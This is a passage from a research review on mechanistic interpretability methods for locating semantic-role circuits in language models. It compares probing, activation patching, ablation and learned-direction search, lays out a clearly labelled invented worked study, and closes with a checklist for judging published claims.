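Later work has improved the scores without settling which circuits are correct. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well in a competition based on *MIB*. Agreement between methods remains low. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, EAP-IG and relevance patching, another gradient-based method, found circuits for the same task that overlapped by only 23%, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks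 overlapped by 56%. A role circuit that only one method finds may therefore reflect the method more than the model.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to remove the dependence on a corrupted prompt. They compute gradients for many paraphrases of each prompt and look for directions the gradients share, assuming that whatever varies belongs to the wording. In GPT-2 Small, the top ten heads the method found for indirect object identification all belonged to the circuit earlier researchers had described. For semantic roles, the paraphrases could include actives, passives and clefts, so that no single construction determines the circuit. Researchers would still need to check that the shared directions concern roles and not just the repeated nouns.

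### A stricter search, from grammar

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* is a better template for a role circuit than COMPASS, although it studies subject–verb agreement rather than semantic roles. In a prompt such as "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to carry the plural number of "keys" past "cabinet" to choose "are". The paper uses gradient scores only to pick candidate neurons, then tests them with both mean ablation and patching.

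In Pythia-1B, the main route for agreement consisted of 18 neurons and one attention head. The circuit also worked on other sentence types and on natural text from Wikipedia. Its parts changed during training even though accuracy stayed high. Two heads carried the information early on, and a different head carried it later. A circuit found at one checkpoint may therefore differ from the one the finished model uses.

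A search for agents and patients could follow the same steps with reversible sentences and a question. It would need both role swaps and changes of voice to identify candidate components. The resulting circuit should work on constructions and nouns not used in the search, and fail on questions unrelated to roles. COMPASS has not tested any of its circuits in this way.

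## Putting the methods together and resolving their disagreements

No published study of agents and patients seems to have used probes, attention scores, patching and ablation on the same model and sentences. The methods often disagree, so researchers who combine them need to decide what order to use them in and how to settle conflicts. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the result to aim for, in which patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

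### An order of work

Methods that cover the whole model cheaply come first, and each narrows the search for the next.

| Step | What it passes on | Result that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask the model who did what | Structures and nouns for which the answers follow the roles | The answers don't change when the participants swap roles |
| 2. Probe every layer at several tokens | Layers and tokens to patch first | The probe does as well on an untrained model, or fails on new structures |
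| 3. Score the attention heads | A shortlist of heads | No head prefers the agent in every structure |
| 4. Patch between sentences with swapped roles | The few places where roles affect the answer | Random vectors or unrelated sentences have the same effect |
| 5. Edit and ablate | A proposed mechanism | Random heads from the same layers matter as much, or the chosen heads matter equally for unrelated tasks |
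| 6. Try new nouns and structures | The range of sentences the claim covers | The mechanism works only on the structures used to find it |

If the model's answers don't reflect the semantic roles, there is no role assignment to trace and the study of that model ends. If a probe or attention score fails, the study can continue, but the researcher has to patch every layer and head instead of a shortlist.

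The behavioural step should record probabilities as well as accuracy. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 Small on two tasks. The model scored 0% on simple sums, so no ablation could lower its accuracy further. It scored 99.5% when continuing a repeated list of words, so an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its answers. The log-probability of the right answer could show damage in both tasks. Gemma-3-27B-IT answered 99% of Dawlah and colleagues' role questions correctly, so an ablation could likewise lower its confidence without changing its answers.

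Probes often leave a wide range of layers to search. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished two tasks along a single direction in Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text. The probe pointed to layers 0 to 15, but edits along that direction had by far their clearest effect at layer 5.

The ablation step needs separate data for choosing heads and for testing them. Huang chose five heads on half of the word lists and removed them on the other half. The log-probability of the right answer fell by 0.412, compared with an average of 0.051 for random heads from the same layers, and none of 1,000 random sets lowered it as much. But removing the chosen heads also affected the sums. The evidence that they mattered more for the word lists was weak (p = 0.078) and became weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Without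 the sums as a second task, the heads would have seemed to be specifically for copying words.

### When the methods disagree

| Conflict | Likely explanations | Experiment that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| A probe succeeds, but editing does nothing | The model doesn't use the information there; the edit is too weak or in the wrong direction; other positions hold the same information | Swap the whole activation. If that works, look for a better direction. If not, swap all the sentence's positions together, then leave out one at a time |
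| A head attends to agents, but removing it does nothing | The head moves little information; other heads do the same work; the code removed something else | Measure the size of the head's contribution, check the code, and remove likely substitutes too |
| A probe fails, but patching works | The information is not linear or depends on the nouns; the patch carries word order or grammar that later layers turn into roles; the patch only does damage | Train probes for the agent's identity, word order and voice. Compare a role swap, a change of voice and a random vector |
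| Patching works, but ablation does not | Several heads each carry enough to change the answer; the researcher counted only changed answers; later heads compensate | Measure how far each intervention shrinks or moves the gap between role-swapped sentences, then remove heads together |

**A probe succeeds, but editing has little effect.** In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers, with two layers of one head each, to close nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, but removing the directions they used had little effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random link. Patching located the same step, restoring nothing before the second layer's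 attention and everything after it.

When Sharma and colleagues changed the model's queries and keys, they found signs that information about nesting depth helps to direct attention, even though editing it elsewhere had no effect. An edit that has no effect in one place therefore doesn't show that the model never uses the information.

The edit may also follow the wrong direction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a probe for true and false statements into features. Removing features chosen partly by how they activate changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing those most closely aligned with the probe.

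**A head may attend to agents even though removing it has no effect.** Attention patterns poorly predict what happens when a head is removed. In a model for tabular data, *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) found two heads in the same layer with equally concentrated attention, only one of which had a large effect when removed. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines heads that help continue a repeated sequence by attending to what came next the first time. Removing the five heads with the strongest pattern reduced this ability by between 3.6% and 63.7%, depending on the model. The loss was smallest in GPT-2 Large, where other heads evidently compensated.

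Removing many heads together can leave too few in the same layers for a separate control group. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the paper's full group contained 443 of 1,024 heads, so the control group had to overlap with it. Removing the control group destroyed 90.5% of the ability.

A programming error can produce the same conflict. Huang found code that zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed the heads together, so the slice didn't belong to any single head. The code should have zeroed the head's output before the mixing step. The resulting effects for GPT-2 Small's 144 heads were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common.

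**A probe fails, but patching works.** Huang and Chang found this in the middle layers of their image model. In a further test, they patched one object's activation from a picture of three objects into a picture of that object alone. The model's count rose from one to two but never reached three. The activation evidently carried something that affected counting, but not a reliable record of the total. In a role study, a patch could similarly carry word order or voice, from which later layers work out the agent. An unsuitable label can also make a probe fail, since a role swap may change the vector in a different direction for each pair of nouns.

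**Patching works, but ablation does not.** Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves that this can happen even without self-repair. If α is the strength of a head's signal in a sentence, and β is the effect of one unit of signal on the logit difference, then

effect of patching the head = β(α_source − α_target)

effect of removing the head = −βα_target

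The effect of patching a head depends on how its signal differs between two sentences, while the effect of removing it depends on its signal in one sentence. Suppose two heads alone determine the logit difference between "lawyer" and "author". Each contributes +1 to that difference in "The lawyer saved the author" and −0.5 in "The author saved the lawyer".

| Change to "The author saved the lawyer" | Logit difference | Answer |
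|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | Author |
| Patch one head from the other sentence | +0.5 | Lawyer |
| Remove one head | −0.5 | Author |

Patching either head changes the answer, but removing either one does not. The two methods agree if the researcher measures the gap between the two sentences' logit differences instead of checking whether the answer changes. That gap is normally 3, and removing one head from both sentences leaves +1 and −0.5, a gap of 1.5. Patching one head also moves the logit difference by 1.5, so each head accounts for half of the effect by both methods.

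This agreement depends on Khemais's assumption that the heads' contributions add up. If removing the heads still shrinks the gap by much less than patching moves it, the heads probably interact, and self-repair is a likely reason. Gong and colleagues tested for self-repair in GPT-2 Small by removing the three main name-copying heads while holding the backup heads they had identified at their normal outputs. The correct name's lead fell sharply, whereas it had barely changed when the backup heads could respond.

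### Choosing heads by removal and recovery

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, use ablation and patching together to choose heads. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 letters, each B or C, and measured its preference between two answer words, "various" and "successful", neither of which was correct. They wanted to explain Δ, the change in the two words' logit difference between prompts with 50 B's and prompts with 150.

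They scored each set of heads in two ways:

removal = 1 − |Δ after ablation| / |Δ|

recovery = 1 − |Δ − shift caused by patching| / |Δ|

Patching replaced the heads' outputs with their averages from prompts with the other count. The recovery score is the mean of the scores in both directions, and overshooting lowers it. The search added one head at a time, up to 12, to raise the average of the removal and recovery scores. The targets were 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery.

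| Order of the letters | Heads chosen | Effect removed | Recovery | Effect removed by random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All B's first | 1 | 90.6% | 0.974 | 2.0% |
| All C's first | 12 | 65.5% | 0.759 | 4.3% |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 0.914 | 6.1% |
| Random | About 7 | 86.6% | 0.823 | 6.9% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the chosen ones. With all C's first, even 12 heads did not reach the removal target. Heads chosen on one letter order also did not reliably work on others. When Li and colleagues tested sets of eight heads on new orders, recovery ranged from −0.84 to 0.89. A role study could have the same problem if it chose heads on active sentences and tested them on passives.

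The effect partly carried over to ordinary language. The model received 16 reports, such as "the item is open" and "the item is not closed", and had to determine whether more of them supported one state than the other. Its accuracy was 77.2%. Removing eight heads chosen using only letter prompts with the answers "yes" and "no" lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Removing eight heads chosen using language prompts lowered it by 15.2 points, and removing random heads lowered it by 0.8.

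Li and colleagues point out that the shared heads may weigh the evidence or may only help produce "yes" or "no". Researchers studying semantic roles can reduce this ambiguity by asking about the agent in some trials and the patient in others.

### Comparing patching with learned directions

*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) compares patching with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction to swap. It uses sentences in which a participant appears away from its usual place. "The man knows who the teacher liked" is complete, but "The man knows that the teacher liked" still needs an object, such as "her". Patching between such pairs shows where a model keeps track of the missing object.

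In Pythia-1B, patching identified the same three heads (heads 5 and 6 in layer 7 and head 2 in layer 9) across seven constructions, including clefts. These heads also scored highly on 20 sentences from real text. The team found no such shared mechanism for "any", which needs a context such as a negative or a question.

DAS and patching agreed best when applied to individual heads, although DAS gave somewhat too much weight to later layers. DAS found weaker effects than patching for the combined output of all the heads in a layer, especially in early and middle layers, even with familiar words. The directions DAS had learned failed to generalise to new words and sentence templates, while the patching results stayed much the same.

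Kumon and Yanaka conclude that DAS had overfitted, which is plausible given its 200 training examples per construction. But the comparison favors patching, which needs no training and moves the whole activation. Patching's stable results show that the location is stable, but they don't show that the activation there carries only information about a missing object. A direction trained on more varied sentences might also have worked.

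The last test increased the output of the three heads by up to 50%. Accuracy on a grammar benchmark generally rose or held steady for sentences with a displaced participant, but it also rose when a phrase separated a verb from the subject it had to agree with. The heads therefore probably do something more general with sentence structure. They are good candidates for a study of roles in Pythia-1B, because "It was the author who the lawyer saved" has the same kind of missing object.

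### A worked study with invented results

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a hypothetical model with 24 layers of 16 heads finds the agent in "The lawyer saved the author". **All results in this example are invented.**

The researcher puts 40 pairs of nouns into active sentences, passives and active clefts ("It was the author who the lawyer saved"), with each noun as the agent in one version and the patient in the other. Each prompt ends with "Who saved someone? The" or "Who was saved? The". The researcher excludes ten noun pairs and all passive clefts ("It was the lawyer who the author was saved by") from the search.

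The passive cleft makes a good final test. In both the ordinary passive and the active cleft, the agent is the second person mentioned, so a component could succeed by choosing the second person whenever the sentence contains "by" or begins with "It was". In the passive cleft, the agent is mentioned first, so following either cue gives the wrong person.

The researcher writes down the thresholds before running anything. The role gap is the difference in log-odds between sentences where the lawyer is the agent and those where the author is the agent.

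| Step | Threshold set in advance | Invented result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | At least 80% right in every structure; role gap of at least 2 | 84% to 97%; role gap 6.0 | Continue |
| Probe that names the agent | At least 75% on a structure left out of training | 86% at the full stop, layer 12 | Patch the full stop first |
| Attention from the final "The" | Agent preferred in all three structures | 6 of 384 heads, four of them in layers 14 to 16 | Keep all six |
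| Role swap at the full stop, layer 12 | Score at least 0.3 above a random vector | 0.03, against 0.02 | Conflict with the probe |
| Role swap at the final "The" | The same | 0.05 after layer 13; 0.90 after layer 16, against 0.50 | Test the four heads in layers 14 to 16 |
| Ablating and patching those four heads, on noun pairs not used to choose them | Removal and recovery of at least 0.70; random heads below 0.20 | 0.80 and 0.80; random heads 0.12 | Continue |
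| Ten new noun pairs | Removal and recovery of at least 0.60 | 0.77 and 0.74 | Passed |
| Passive clefts | The same | 0.58 and 0.31 | Failed |

The random vector scores 0.50 at the final "The" merely by wiping out the model's preference.

The methods disagree at the full stop, where the probe can read the agent but a role swap has almost no effect. Either the model doesn't use this information, or it could use it but relies on the nouns when both are available. Swapping every word of the sentence except the full stop gives a score of 0.97, which fits both explanations.

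To separate them, the researcher blocks all attention from the question to the two nouns and leaves the full stop visible. The role gap falls from 6.0 to 0.4. Blocking attention to the two instances of "the" instead leaves it at 5.9, so blocking attention does not in itself disrupt the model. The full stop therefore cannot replace the nouns. A probe can decode the agent there, but the model does not use that information to answer this question. It might still use it for something else, such as continuing the story.

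The four heads could determine which noun is the agent, or they could copy a noun that earlier components have already identified. To test this, the researcher patches only the heads' attention weights, matched word by word, between "It was the lawyer who saved the author" and "It was the lawyer who the author saved". The sentences have the same words and the same first noun, but the lawyer and the author swap roles. The patch moves the answer by 68% of the role gap, above the preset threshold of 50%, so where the heads attend affects the answer.

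The researcher can now claim that four heads in layers 14 to 16 select the agent and carry it to the answer in active sentences, passives and active clefts. The claim does not cover passive clefts, where the model is right 84% of the time but these heads explain too little of its behaviour. Finding out how the heads identify the agent would require path patching from earlier components.

### Experiments run by AI systems

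AI systems can run many of these experiments themselves. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave a system built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six known circuits, along with tools for patching and for reading attention. The system proposed hypotheses, wrote test prompts and described each component's function, using about 14 tool calls per component. Its descriptions often matched the published ones, but no more closely than those the same model produced by interpreting a fixed set of results in one pass.

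Matching published work is also a flawed test. When asked directly, Claude could recite the circuit for indirect object identification, including the head numbers. Memory does not fully explain the system's performance on that circuit, which became much worse when noise made up more than 70% of the system's experimental results. The published descriptions can be doubtful too. On ordinary text, one head that earlier researchers had labelled as attending to the previous token gave that token the most attention in only 42% of cases.

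Semantic roles would be a fairer test, because there is no established circuit for the system to remember. Haklay and colleagues also use a different measure that needs no published answer. They swap the weights of two heads that supposedly do the same job and check whether the model's output stays the same. By this measure, the published groups of heads scored better on average than the system's in all five circuits tested. Claude Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, so these results are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

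### A checklist for judging a published claim

Mueller and colleagues judge a causal explanation by whether it uses few components, covers varied data, explains only the behaviour in question and stays faithful to the model. They note that researchers commonly measure faithfulness but rarely test whether an explanation is specific to the behaviour or covers new kinds of data. These questions apply their criteria to semantic roles:

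1. Do the sentences separate the agent from the subject, the first noun and the more plausible doer? If they are all active, the claim is about subjects at most.
2. Does the paper name the model, its size, the layer and the token? A result for one model may not hold for another.
3. Did the researchers choose components and thresholds before looking at the test data?
4. Does the wording match the experiment, so that a claim of use rests on an intervention and not on a probe alone?
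5. Did the probe work on new nouns and new structures, and better than on an untrained model?
6. Did the patch do more than a random vector, and did it raise the right answer as well as lower the wrong one?
7. Did the ablation do more damage than removing random heads from the same layers, and did unrelated tasks survive it?
8. If an intervention had no effect, did the researchers show that the same method can detect a component known to matter, and did they remove likely substitutes?
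9. Does the paper report log-probabilities or logit differences, or only the share of answers that changed?
10. Does a second method support the result? If the methods disagree, did the researchers run an experiment to find out why?
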